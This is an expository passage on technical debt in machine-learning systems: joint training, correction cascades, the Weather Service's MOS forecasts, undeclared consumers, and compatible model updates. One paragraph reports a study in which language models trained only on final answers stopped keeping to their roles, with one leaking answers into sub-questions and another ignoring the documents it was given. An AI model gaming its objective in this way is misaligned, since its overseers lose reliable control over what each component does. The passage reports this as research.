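One possible fix is to train the models jointly. If the pedestrian detector's errors were used to adjust both models, the depth model would learn which of its mistakes hurt detection. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, can do this when every step between the models is differentiable, meaning that the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the step's input changes its output.

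*End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (Qian, Garg and colleagues, 2020) presents such a system for the same kind of driving task. On KITTI scenes of moderate difficulty, joint training raised P-RCNN's AP3D from 50.1 to 51.7 for cars and from 21.3 to 24.9 for pedestrians. Training each part separately for longer gave no such benefit, so the gain did not come from extra computation alone. The improvement for cars was still modest, and the score remained far below the 78.9 that the detector achieved with a real laser scanner.

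When training the depth and detection networks jointly, Qian and colleagues kept the original depth loss and balanced it against the detection loss. They warn that using detection loss alone could lead the networks to pass an arbitrary code between them that no longer represents depth. A depth model trained that way might work well with its own detector but be useless to any other, which would make both harder to replace.

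In many production systems, joint training isn't available at all. *Fixes That Fail* lists several reasons:

- A cloud provider may own one of the models, so its customers cannot change it.
- The models may use incompatible software, or their training data may sit in different data centres.
- One model may need an update every few hours, while another is too expensive to retrain that often.
- Some models, such as the decision trees that engineers often use to select features, are not differentiable.
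- An upstream model may have hundreds or thousands of downstream models, and somebody would have to decide how much weight each deserves.

The last reason is that components can need different things from a shared model, which would remain true even if the technical problems disappeared. The car detector needs accurate depth estimates at long range and the pedestrian detector needs them nearby, so a shared depth model has to compromise. Downstream developers may also have to compromise when another company owns the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) analyses developers who fine-tune such a model. They cannot change a constraint that the company built into it, so they have to trade their own requirements against performance.

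Systems built from several language models face similar obstacles. They contain components that block ordinary backpropagation, as *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) points out, so researchers have looked for other ways to ensure that improving a component improves the whole system. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) give each component a learned scorer that predicts how much the component's output will help the final result. To train a scorer, they run the system as far as that component, sample two outputs, run the rest of the system on each, and record which leads to the better result. They then tune the component to raise its score, but keep the change only if the whole system improves on a small validation set.

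The method improved all five systems it was tested on. A product recommender's accuracy rose from 21.2% to 24.2%, and the score of a system that answers questions from several documents rose from 33.8 to 50.5. DSPy, an established tool for tuning prompts, also raised the question-answering score but lowered the recommender's accuracy to 18.2%. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative. Their results show a smaller but still substantial gain of about 10.6% if the comparison always uses the highest-scoring alternative, including the untuned system.

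Ordinary judgements of quality also predict a component's usefulness poorly. Given two outputs from the same component, the learned scorers picked the one that led to a better final result 78% of the time. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

Smaller experiments suggest that careful tuning may sometimes only recover the accuracy lost by dividing the work. In *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (2026), splitting the evidence for a question among several agents reduced accuracy from 92% to 80.1% on one dataset and from 87.5% to 72.7% on another. Tuning the messages between agents, with credit assigned to each agent separately, brought accuracy back to within 1% of the original. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), an agent based on a small language model did best with tool use alone. Its average score over ten runs was 0.233, compared with 0.177 with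 all the other components added.

Optimising only the final result causes a different problem. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained pairs of language models by rewarding correct final answers. In one pair, a larger model was supposed to break a question into simpler ones for a smaller model to solve. Accuracy rose, but the larger model came to include the answer in 60% of its questions, up from 14%. When the researchers trained it to keep to its role, 86% of the accuracy gain disappeared.

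In the researchers' other system, a model was supposed to answer from documents it received, but after training it relied more on its own memory. When the researchers swapped in a document that implied the opposite answer, the model's accuracy in following the new evidence was 0.54, close to chance, down from 0.86 before training. This makes the system harder to change, because its owners could update the documents and find that many of the answers stayed the same.

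Training components separately, with no link to the final result, can fail far more severely. In *ZeroGraph* (2026), researchers divided the language model GPT-2 Large into blocks and trained each block towards a local target. Every block improved by its local measure, but in the version without an additional anchor to hold the blocks together, the assembled model predicted only 5.74% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly, compared with 34.89% for the same model trained as a whole.

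*Optimas* tunes components locally and checks the effect on the whole system. Under its assumptions, the method converges to a point where no change to a single component would improve the system. Changing two components together might still improve it, but a procedure that accepts only one beneficial change at a time would never find that improvement.

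## Models built to correct other models

Engineers can also create a system that no single change will improve by building one model to correct another. Suppose a weather company has a model, A, that forecasts the average air temperature over a region. An airport in the region wants its own forecasts, and at the airport A reads 3 degrees too warm. A new model would take months to build, so a team trains a small model, B, that takes A's forecast and learns how much to subtract:

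B = A − 3.

A year later, the highways department asks for the surface temperature of a nearby road, which at night is usually 2 degrees colder than the air at the airport. Another team builds C on top of B:

C = B − 2.

A correction cascade is a series of models in which each corrects the output of the one before. Sculley and colleagues see why teams build them, since learning a small correction is a fast way to solve a problem slightly different from the one the original model solves. But the correction depends on the original model, which makes later improvements to that model much harder to analyse, and further layers add to the difficulty.

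Then A's owners repair the fault that caused the warm readings. A is now right at the airport, but B still subtracts 3, so the airport forecast is 3 degrees too cold. So is the road forecast, although nobody has changed B or C. Refitting B so that it subtracts nothing would fix both. But if the road team notices the problem first, it may refit its model to C = B + 1. The road forecast is then right until the airport team refits B, which makes the road forecast 3 degrees too warm. On a night when the road surface is at −1 °C, C would forecast 2 °C, and the highways department might not send out its gritting lorries.

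### When either change alone makes things worse

In this example the repair gains the airport nothing in the end, because B had already removed A's constant error. Real improvements often reduce random errors too, which a fixed subtraction can't remove. Suppose the repair also lowers the standard deviation of A's random errors from 2 degrees to 1.5. The mean squared error is the square of the constant error plus the variance of the random errors, which gives these figures at the airport:

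| | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 3² + 2² = 13 | 0² + 2² = 4 |
| A repaired, B unchanged | 0² + 1.5² = 2.25 | 3² + 1.5² = 11.25 |
| A unchanged, B's subtraction removed | 3² + 2² = 13 | 3² + 2² = 13 |
| A repaired, B's subtraction removed | 0² + 1.5² = 2.25 | 0² + 1.5² = 2.25 |

Making both changes together cuts the airport forecast's error from 4 to 2.25, but making only one raises it to 11.25 or 13, depending on which is made. This is an improvement deadlock. A company that approves a change only if it immediately improves the final forecast would reject either change on its own.

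Some repairs don't cause a deadlock. If this one had shifted A's average forecast by less than about 1.3 degrees, the fall in random error would have outweighed the shift, and the airport forecast would have improved at once. A deadlock is also easier to resolve than a self-defeating improvement, which harms a downstream model even after that model is retrained. Here, refitting B solves the problem, provided B's owners can refit it when A changes.

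Sculley and colleagues state the idea of an improvement deadlock in one sentence and give no example. A US weather forecasting system decades older than their paper provides one.

### Correcting the weather forecast

The US National Weather Service runs physical models that calculate how temperature, wind and humidity will develop across a grid of points. Since the late 1960s, it has passed their output through regression equations, a method called Model Output Statistics (MOS). Each equation has the form

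Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + … + aₖXₖ,

where Y might be tomorrow's maximum temperature at one airport. Most of the X's are outputs of the physical model, and others may be recent observations or the time of year. Developers choose the coefficients by comparing past forecasts from the physical model with the weather that followed.

Antolik and Baker, in *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples*, write that these equations remove systematic errors from the physical forecast, account for local effects, and predict quantities that the physical model does not calculate. MOS therefore does more than B does for the airport, but depends on its upstream model in the same way.

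The method's inventors knew from the start that it depended on the physical model staying much the same. Dallavalle, in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, quotes a 1968 paper in which Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry wrote that the physical model should change little while developers collect the past forecasts, and should "still be essentially the same when the technique is used". The method had this dependence because it learned the physical model's particular errors and could allow for them, which was also its main advantage.

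The Weather Service issued its first MOS forecast for the whole contiguous United States in January 1972. The system had about 3,000 equations in the early 1970s and eventually grew to 3.7 million. Some equations took the results of others as inputs. The 1993 snowfall equations, for example, could use MOS forecasts of the chance of precipitation and the chance that it would be frozen.

Meanwhile, other people in the same agency kept improving the physical models. In August 1980, they replaced the model behind the Alaskan forecasts before MOS developers had equations for a suitable alternative. The developers fed the new model's output into the old equations, and the forecasts deteriorated. New equations arrived in September 1982. Dallavalle gives no figure for the loss. A similar substitution in 1976 had done little harm to temperature forecasts, probably partly because the two physical models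 had similar physics and numerical methods.

MOS developers also tried to protect their equations in advance. In 1980, they stopped using temperature predictors from the lowest layer of one physical model because its owners planned to change it. For wind, they found they could drop the corresponding predictors without significant loss of quality.

Coordination worked even better in 1990. The owners of a physical model ran a proposed version alongside the current one for four weeks before making the change. MOS developers found that the change would have little or no effect on their temperature, wind and precipitation forecasts but would harm their cloud forecasts, because it altered humidity high in the atmosphere. They refitted the cloud equations without that humidity variable and put them into service before the physical model changed. They avoided the deadlock altogether because they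 had advance warning and could trace the fault to one input.

### Replacing the Eta model

A larger change came on 20 June 2006, when the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, which run the Weather Service's physical models, replaced a regional model called Eta with the Nonhydrostatic Mesoscale Model (NMM). They also replaced the system that estimates the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. The MOS equations belonged to a different unit, the Meteorological Development Laboratory.

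The laboratory had tested the effect beforehand. From March to May 2006, it fed the output of the NMM into the old Eta equations and compared the results with the regular Eta MOS forecasts at 335 weather stations. Antolik and Baker report that the average temperature error rose by as much as 0.5°F, depending on the forecast's lead time. At the shortest lead times, where MOS is usually most accurate, accuracy fell by up to 25%.

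The results for dewpoint, a measure of moisture, were more confusing. Its average error rose less than temperature's, and its systematic error became much smaller. Antolik and Baker could not explain this with confidence. The NMM might have been better at forecasting moisture, or the three months might just have suited it. They did not conclude from this result that the old dewpoint equations could be used with the new model.

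The agency went ahead with the NMM but kept the corrections on the old model. It began running an interim version of Eta twice a day "expressly to support production of the Eta MOS". This was an extreme form of the frozen input signal that Sculley and colleagues recommend, since the agency had to keep an entire physical model running to preserve it. Forecasters did not receive the interim model's direct output, so they could no longer compare a MOS forecast with the physical forecast it was based on, as many normally would when deciding how far to trust the guidance.

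The Weather Service began using replacement equations in December 2008, two and a half years after the switch. It then no longer needed to run the interim Eta, and the laboratory expected that retiring it would free computing time for other work. Antolik and Baker do not say when the interim Eta stopped running.

This case only partly fits the definition of an improvement deadlock. The old equations clearly did worse with the new model, and the laboratory could not refit them properly before the switch because it had too little output from the NMM. But Antolik and Baker do not compare the uncorrected forecasts of the two physical models, so their test doesn't show that the NMM was more accurate than Eta, although the agency intended it as an improvement. The deadlock was also limited to the corrected forecasts. The agency still adopted the NMM, and the losses of up to 25% occurred in a test,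 before any forecaster had to rely on the old equations with the new model.

### Refitting on old and new data

In the laboratory's experience, reliable equations usually need at least two six-month seasons of data from a stable physical model. It didn't have two such seasons when it set out to replace the Eta equations in mid-2007. The modellers had also made extensive changes to the NMM on 19 December 2006, in the middle of its first winter.

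The developers therefore tried fitting equations to a mix of data from Eta and both versions of the NMM. In early tests at 49 stations, equations fitted to a longer, mixed sample had smaller errors than those fitted only to the NMM's first half-season or first full winter. The laboratory then built a full prototype from one winter of Eta data and one of NMM data. Its temperature and dewpoint errors were smaller than those of the old equations running on the NMM, and close to or smaller than those of the regular Eta MOS.

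It may seem odd that adding output from a discarded model should help. A single constant correction shows the trade-off. Suppose the developers have n days of data from the new model and m days from the old one, the constant errors of the two models differ by d, and the daily random errors have standard deviation s. If they use only the new data, the expected squared error in the estimated correction is

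s² / n.

If they pool all the data, it is

s² / (n + m) + (m × d / (n + m))².

The extra days reduce the effect of chance, but the old model's different error pulls the correction away from the right value. Pooling is better when

d < s × √(1/n + 1/m).

With 90 days of data from each model and a standard deviation of 4 degrees, pooling helps if the constant errors differ by less than about 0.6 degrees. This limit applies if the days are independent. Real forecast errors often persist for several days, so the samples contain less information and the limit is higher. In the airport example, the repair changed the constant error by 3 degrees, so pooling equal amounts of old and new data would leave the forecast 1.5 degrees too cold.

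Antolik and Baker likewise expect mixed data to help while the versions of the physical model remain "substantively similar", and they doubt that the method would work with two models of markedly different design. The last version of Eta was apparently close enough to the NMM for mixing the recent data to work. The old MOS equations may have failed on the NMM because they came from a much earlier version of Eta, which probably differed a good deal from both the last version and the NMM.

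The old data helped only a little in the most demanding test. The laboratory compared its prototype with equations fitted only to one winter of NMM data, and tested both on the whole of the following winter. The prototype was slightly more accurate, but the average temperature errors differed by no more than 0.2°F. Refitting on mixed data did end the deadlock, although much of the improvement may have come from including any data at all from the new model. Even half a season of the new model's data greatly reduced the systematic error in dewpoint.

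### Why pooled equations lost less accuracy

The change of model affected some equations more than others. For temperature, dewpoint and wind, the laboratory fits a separate equation to each station. Rain is less frequent, and a single station rarely provides enough cases, so the developers pool data from stations with similar climates and fit one regional equation. When they ran the old equations on the NMM, the accuracy score for six-hour rain probabilities worsened by no more than about 5%, and only at the longer lead times.

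Pooling stations can protect a correction equation when the physical model changes. Suppose the old model is 3 degrees too warm at one station and 1 degree too cold at another. Separate corrections of −3 and +1 remove both errors, while a pooled correction uses the average, −1, and leaves an error of 2 degrees at each station. Then a new model is 1 degree too cold at the first station and 3 degrees too warm at the second. The separate corrections now produce errors of 4 degrees at both stations, while the pooled correction still produces errors of 2. Pooling made the original forecasts less accurate, but it also kept the correction from fitting local errors that the new model no longer made.

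Antolik and Baker offer this as one explanation. Another is that temperature equations rely more on the lowest levels of the physical model, which modellers change most often. The test doesn't separate the two, because temperature and rain differed both in the kind of equation and in the inputs. The dewpoint equations also complicate the first explanation, because they were single-station equations with the same predictors as the temperature equations, yet their average error rose less.

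Equations that perform nearly as well after the physical model changes may gain little from a refit. The laboratory's prototype for rain performed about as well as the old equations did on either physical model. A team with limited time can therefore refit the closely tuned corrections first and leave the pooled ones until it has more data.

### The Nested Grid Model

The Weather Service kept another old model, the Nested Grid Model (NGM), running for even longer. It introduced the NGM in March 1985 and ended it on 3 March 2009, along with all the products that depended on it (National Weather Service, *Termination of the NGM and NGM-Based Products*, 2009). Development had stopped in 1998, according to the National Weather Service's *Proposed Termination of the NGM and Related NGM-Based Products* (2008), though another account gives 1993. The NGM ran twice a day and forecast 48 hours ahead.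 By then, the agency's global model forecast 384 hours ahead, and newer models had better physics and finer grids.

MOS was at least part of the reason for keeping the NGM. The National Weather Service's *Explanation of Current NGM MOS*, last updated in August 1999, records that forecasters inside and outside the agency had asked for at least a year of overlap between the NGM's MOS forecasts and a new set based on the global model. The agency planned to keep the old forecasts until about April 2001, and because their equations needed the NGM's output, it had to keep the NGM as well.

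That explains why the model was still running in 2001, but not why it ran for another eight years. Gaps in the new forecasts may account for some of the delay. Dallavalle reports that the new short-range bulletins for the two main daily runs were complete by July 2001 except for snowfall amounts, which were added in December 2003. The NGM ran for another five years after that. The 2008 proposal lists MOS, a trajectory model and other products that would disappear, but doesn't explain why any of them had been kept. It is reasonable to say that MOS users helped keep the NGM running, but not that MOS was the only reason it lasted until 2009.

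The agency needed only eight months of notice and consultation to remove a model that had been in service for 24 years. It asked for comments on 1 July 2008, announced its decision on 6 November and switched the model off the following March.

### Ways to avoid a cascade

Sculley and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid a correction cascade. The first is to train the original model to make the correction. In the airport example, the company could add an input to A that marks whether a forecast is for the region, the airport or the road, and train A on data from all three. Retraining A would then adjust the three forecasts together. But one team must now serve all three customers, and a change made for the road could shift the forecast for the region.

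The second is to build a separate model for the new problem. If the airport had its own model, built without A's output, a repair to A could neither harm nor improve it, and the company would have two models to maintain.

Neither option suited Eta well. Eta calculated its forecasts from physical equations, so developers could not add an airport label and retrain it on station records. A statistical model that did not use a physical forecast would have lacked the most useful information available.

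The Weather Service had another method, "perfect prog", which makes a correction less dependent on any particular upstream model. Developers fit the equations to estimates of the actual state of the atmosphere instead of to a model's forecasts, and later feed forecasts into them. Suppose that 2 of A's 3 degrees of error at the airport come from a fault in A, and the other 1 arises because the airport is 1 degree cooler than the region. A perfect prog equation would subtract only 1 degree. The airport forecast would be 2 degrees too warm until A's owners repaired the fault, and then it would be correct.

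The agency used a modified version of perfect prog for the NGM from May 1987, when it did not yet have enough stable output for MOS. It used the method again in December 1992 for temperature and precipitation forecasts up to eight days ahead, this time adding a calibration step to remove the remaining systematic errors. The calibration made the temperature forecasts considerably more accurate, but because it was fitted to the physical model's errors, it also brought back some of the dependence that perfect prog avoids. After a series of problems, the developers replaced the perfect prog equations with MOS in 1994 and 1995 but kept the calibration, which left a three-stage cascade of physical model, MOS and calibration.

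The most promising remedy may be to run the new model on old cases. In 1988, the agency reran the NGM on a year of past weather, which gave MOS developers an extra year of consistent data. Antolik and Baker think two or three years of reruns with the latest version of a physical model would probably be enough for most MOS equations.

In 1988, the reruns took about four months on a supercomputer. For many machine-learning systems, the same step takes far less computing. If the news site has logged the inputs to its click model, it can run a new version on a year of old headlines and refit the downstream models before release. The difficulty may therefore be smaller than in the Eta case for a company that owns both models and has kept its data. A team that buys its upstream model from a supplier is in a weaker position if it cannot run the old and new versions side by side.

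### Calibration and filter layers

Many smaller corrections look less like models and are easier to overlook. One example is a calibration layer, which converts a model's raw scores into numbers that match real frequencies. Sculley and colleagues mention in passing that teams who treat a machine-learning package as a black box may surround it with such layers, which "can lock in assumptions".

If the news site trained its click model on only one non-click in ten, it would need a calibration layer to divide the inflated odds by ten. Suppose a new team later has enough computing power to train on the complete log. The new model gives the right probability by itself, but the layer still divides the odds by ten, so a headline with a real click probability of 0.02 receives a score of 0.002. Only headlines with a real probability above about 0.17 would clear the threshold of 0.020, which could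 leave the front page almost empty. The team can prevent this in minutes by deleting the layer when the new model goes live, provided somebody remembers why the layer is there.

A filter on a language model's output is also a correction. It blocks the answers it classifies as unacceptable. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are unacceptable and the filter catches 90% of them, so 0.2% of all answers are unacceptable ones that reach users. A new version halves the model's rate to 1%. If the remaining bad answers resemble the old ones, the filter still catches 90% of them, and 0.1% get through. Unlike the subtraction in the airport example, a filter does not overshoot just because the model makes fewer errors.

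The new version may make different kinds of errors. If the filter recognises only 30% of them, unacceptable answers reach users 0.7% of the time, more than three times as often as before, even though the model itself has improved. The team then has to retrain the filter on the new version's mistakes, which are harder to collect because they are rarer. To find 1,000 of them, it would have to check about 100,000 answers, compared with 50,000 for the old version.

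## Consumers of a model's output that its owner does not know about

A model's owner can warn only the consumers it knows about. The Weather Service's modellers could give MOS developers advance warning in 1990 because they knew that MOS used their forecasts.

Suppose a payments company has a model that estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. The fraud team uses the scores to block payments and also writes them to a shared table so that its engineers can investigate complaints. An engineer on the refunds team, who needs a quick way to pick out suspicious refund requests, finds the table and writes a rule that sends any request with a fraud score above 0.8 to a human reviewer. The rule works well. The table is open to the whole company, so the engineer needs no permission, and nobody records that refunds now depend on the scores.

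The refunds rule is an undeclared consumer. Sculley and colleagues expect such consumers wherever a model's predictions are widely accessible, either live or in logs, because engineers under deadline pressure use the most convenient signal. This is often a sensible choice for the team that makes it. The refunds team got in an afternoon what might otherwise have taken months to build, but the fraud team took on the resulting technical debt without knowing it.

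### What breaks when the scores change

A year later, the fraud team finds that its scores are about 0.1 too high over most of the range. For example, only 75% of the payments that score around 0.85 are fraudulent. The team recalibrates the model, which lowers those scores by 0.1, and adjusts its own threshold for blocking payments to match. The model still ranks payments in the same order and its probabilities are more accurate, so the new version passes all the team's tests.

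On an ordinary day, 1,000 refund requests used to score above 0.8, 600 of them between 0.8 and 0.9. Those 600 now score between 0.7 and 0.8, so no one reviews them and the customers get their money automatically. If their average score is now 0.75 and the scores are right, about 450 of the 600 are fraudulent. No program reports an error, because 0.75 is a valid score, and the reviewers notice only that their queue is shorter.

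Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would restore the old queue, but it may be the wrong fix. If the refunds team chose 0.8 because it had enough reviewers for 1,000 requests a day, it should lower the threshold. If it chose 0.8 because a review is worth the cost only when fraud is at least 80% likely, the old scores were too high and the shorter queue is correct. Even if the fraud team found the rule, it would need the refunds team to explain why it chose 0.8.

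The same recalibration can harm other kinds of consumer. Suppose the finance department has trained a model to forecast losses from the fraud scores, and that model learned to subtract 0.1 from each score. Like the airport's model, it keeps subtracting after the recalibration, so it treats a payment with a 30% chance of fraud as having a 20% chance. Unlike in the airport's case, the upstream team doesn't know that anyone is correcting its output.

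A manager receives a monthly report with the average score for large payments. The score falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and she concludes that fraud has dropped by more than a quarter. She might then cut the fraud team's budget.

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) describes a face recognition system that helps people identify the subjects of American Civil War photographs. The system returns every photograph with a confidence score above 0.50, a threshold that suited the old model but had a different meaning for the new one. At that threshold, the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one returned 20.

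The shorter lists were mostly an improvement here, because the new model found a larger share of the correct matches (0.76, against 0.54 for the old model) and ranked them higher. But they would still have caused errors in a program designed for hundreds of candidates, or misled a volunteer who judged how common a face was by the length of the list.

The problem arises partly because programs usually pass a score along as a bare number. Sculley and colleagues count this among the warning signs of a badly designed system. They argue that in a robust system, a prediction would include information about the model that produced it and how other programs should use it. The refunds rule could then at least check a label such as "version 3, recalibrated in May".

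The fraud team could also replace the scores with three labels, "low", "medium" and "high". It could then move the cut-offs whenever it recalibrated the model, so that every payment kept its label. Other teams would no longer be able to choose their own thresholds, which may be why they wanted the scores.

### Visibility debt at Google

Programmers had this problem with ordinary code before they had it with models. *Searching for Build Debt* (Morgenthaler, Gridnev and colleagues, 2012) describes how it arose at Google, where almost all code was in one shared repository. Each project had a build file that listed the other code it used. At first, any project could depend on the internal details of any other. Only the consumer's build file recorded the dependency, so a team would learn that it had broken another project when it received a complaint.

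Google later added a setting that let teams restrict who could use their code, but few teams turned it on. They tended to see the need for it only after trying to change something and discovering unexpected clients. Morgenthaler and colleagues use the term "visibility debt" for the work of adding restrictions afterwards and separating the projects again. They report that some changes required slow work on the code of previously unknown clients and that others "couldn't be made at all". This is first-hand evidence that undeclared consumers can block a change completely, although they don't say how often it happened or whether anyone later found a workaround.

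A consumer can also be hidden behind another one. In one of their examples, a program uses a library without listing it as a dependency, which works because another dependency happens to bring the library in. When the owners of that dependency stop using the library, the program breaks. The payments company could have the same problem if the refunds team copied the fraud scores into its own table and a third team started reading the copy. A record of who reads the original table would show only the refunds team.

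In June 2011, Google made new code private by default unless its owners chose to share it. The plan had met much opposition. Some engineers called it "un-Googley" and expected teams to refuse to share, which would lead others to copy code instead. Others feared that it would break builds across the company. The group behind the change had first asked every team to update its own files by a deadline, but after these complaints the group itself marked the tens of thousands of existing files as public. The switch then went smoothly. The group saw no sign of widespread copying and heard of no team that had refused to share.

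Engineers still opened many build files to other projects under the new default. Of the 2,000 build files created most recently by February 2012, 40% were deliberately public, 32% were open to selected projects, and 25% were private, either by default or by choice. The remaining 3% carried the label for old public files, which engineers had sometimes copied without thinking. For many teams, then, the benefit of sharing outweighed the risk. The main effect of the change was that most teams now decided whether to share.

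The change slowed the growth of Google's technical debt but did not reduce it, because the old files stayed public and all the existing dependencies remained.

Sculley and colleagues treat undeclared consumers as the machine-learning version of visibility debt, but a model's undeclared consumers are probably harder to find than that comparison suggests. At Google, a hidden client had at least written its dependency into a build file that someone could search. A script that reads a model's output from a log may leave no such entry, and finding it requires separate tools. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or strict service agreements, which would make the refunds engineer ask the fraud team before using its model's output. The fraud team would then have to answer such requests, and some useful reuse would never happen.

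### Hyrum's law

A model's owner needs to know both who uses its output and which properties of that output they rely on. Hyrum Wright, an engineer who worked on large-scale code changes at Google, noticed that even the simplest change to a library could cause failures in some distant system, and his colleagues named the observation after him. *Software Engineering at Google* states that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of what its owner promises in the documentation.

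The book's example is a hash table, a structure that stores items in no guaranteed order. If one version always returns "durian" before "carrot", some program will come to rely on that. Engineers may later want a different order because it is faster or resists a kind of attack, and the change will break the program. Some programming languages therefore shuffle the order on purpose so that nobody can depend on it. Some programmers then came to depend on the shuffling itself, using it as a crude source of random numbers.

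A model has many more observable behaviours than a hash table. These include the scale of its scores, how fast it answers, how often it gives exactly the same score twice, and the kinds of case it gets wrong. A team might learn that the fraud model never gives a payment under £5 a score above 0.8, and stop checking those payments. The fraud team has not promised this in any documentation and may not know it is true.

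Hyrum's law is a generalisation from experience, and it applies only when a system has enough users. A model with three consumers may have many behaviours that nobody relies on. The book describes the problem as something engineers can reduce but never eliminate, and it advises owners to weigh the value of a change against the work of finding and repairing what it breaks. This is a reason to expect changes to take a lot of work, but it does not establish how often that work is enough to prevent them.

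### When the model is the forgotten consumer

The model can also be the forgotten consumer. An engineer who checked the other programs for remaining users of the old product numbers would have found none. The 2014 paper, as *Machine Learning* quotes it, sets the story after two teams merge and stresses that the person who removes the numbers acts "with good intent". The company's plan to retire the numbers would not have made the learning algorithm rely on them any less.

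Here the model's owners could have protected themselves by regularly removing each input in turn, retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy, as Sculley and colleagues recommend. If accuracy barely falls without the old numbers because the model still has the new ones, the team can drop the old numbers at a time of its choosing. The test takes a lot of computation for a large model, since one with 500 inputs needs 500 training runs. It also protects the team only from inputs the model can do without. If the old numbers still carry useful information, the team has to tell whoever maintains them that the model needs them.

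### People who have learned when to trust a model

People adapt to a model too. A doctor who has worked with a diagnostic system for a year has some idea when it tends to be wrong, and she saves time by checking only those cases. An update can make that knowledge outdated.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. A doctor using it has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

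This can do harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the doctor catches them all because she checks every younger patient herself. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all of them concern elderly patients, whom she doesn't check. As a result, 20 errors get past her instead of none, even though the model makes 30 fewer than before.

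A colleague who trusts the system only for younger patients would go from 50 errors to zero after the same update. Whether an update is safe therefore depends on what each user has learned.

Bansal and colleagues define two kinds of compatible update. An update is locally compatible with a user if the new model is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old model was right. It is globally compatible if the new model is right wherever the old one was, which protects every user but is hard to achieve. They measure how close an update comes to this second standard with a compatibility score:

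C = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right.

In the hospital example, C is 930 / 950, or about 98%. An update can score this high and still do harm, because its few new errors may all be in cases that a user no longer checks.

The researchers tested the effect on people with a game. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also choose to have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all its advice would have earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To make money, the workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square.

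Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the updated Marvin erred only on some of the kinds of objects it had erred on before, such as small blue squares, and these workers did better than they would have with no update. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Those workers had to learn a new pattern, so they did worse than they would have with the old Marvin. Performance later settled again.

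The payments made this result more likely. A worker who knew Marvin's pattern perfectly could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the 75 remaining objects, that added up to 15 cents, less than the cost of accepting one piece of wrong advice. The penalty was deliberately high, to imitate decisions in medicine or the courts. Where mistakes do less harm, or people use the new version for much longer, a more accurate model could easily gain people more than they lose while learning its pattern. The labels were also random, so the workers, unlike doctors, had no expertise to fall back on.

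Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a logistic regression that predicted deaths. Its second version misclassified 60% of the cases that the first had classified correctly. Few production teams retrain on 25 times as much data at once, so routine updates may be less disruptive than these.

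### Training a new model to respect the old one

Bansal and colleagues propose a change to the training loss. For each example, the new loss is

L + λD,

where L is the usual log loss and D is the same log loss again if the old model got the example right, and zero if it did not. With λ = 1, an error on a case the old model handled correctly counts twice. Raising λ makes the update more compatible but can reduce its accuracy. In their experiments, the first gains in compatibility cost little accuracy and the later ones cost more. The longer conference paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), also reports that developers can use the method to explore this trade-off on different datasets.

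The method makes the old model's behaviour part of the new model's objective. It preserves only the old model's correct predictions, and it assumes that "correct" means the same for both models. If the hospital decided to predict which patients would benefit from a support programme instead of which would return, the old model's correct predictions would no longer be correct for the new purpose. The penalty would then pull the new model back towards the old objective.

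A model that serves many people can't easily match what each of them has learned about it. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adapted the loss to individual users and improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users. The gap between those figures suggests that users depend on a model in quite different ways. To personalize a model like this, a company would need a record of each user's experience with it, and perhaps a separate version for each user.

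Another option is to tell people that the model has changed. Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people would notice by themselves. Each of 252 participants searched for matching photographs eight times, each time with either the old or the new face recognition model, and judged after each search whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% of cases where it had not. The number of results differed greatly between the two models but had no significant effect on these judgements.

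The participants were newcomers who searched for a different person almost every time, so a change of model was hard to tell from a change of photograph. People with longer experience may notice more. Mohanty and colleagues mention GitHub Copilot users discussing changes in the programming assistant's suggestions, and complaints about updates to the companion chatbot Replika. The real photograph site let its users switch between the two models, so they can keep using what they learned about the old one, but only while the site keeps it running.

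Users who don't notice an update may carry on as before. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding that just announcing an update can help repair trust after a failure. But the doctor can't learn from such an announcement that elderly patients are now the ones to check. The developer can tell her that only if it has found out where the new errors are.

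### Prompts written for one version

Applications built on language models have the same kind of dependency in their prompts, the written instructions they send to the model. Suppose the news site asks a language model to label each incoming story with one word, "urgent" or "routine". A program sends the story to an editor if the reply is exactly "urgent" and otherwise files it as routine. An engineer adjusts the prompt until the current version of the model behaves reliably. Then the provider releases a better version, which sometimes replies "Urgent: bridge closed". This answer is correct and more informative, but the program files the story as routine.

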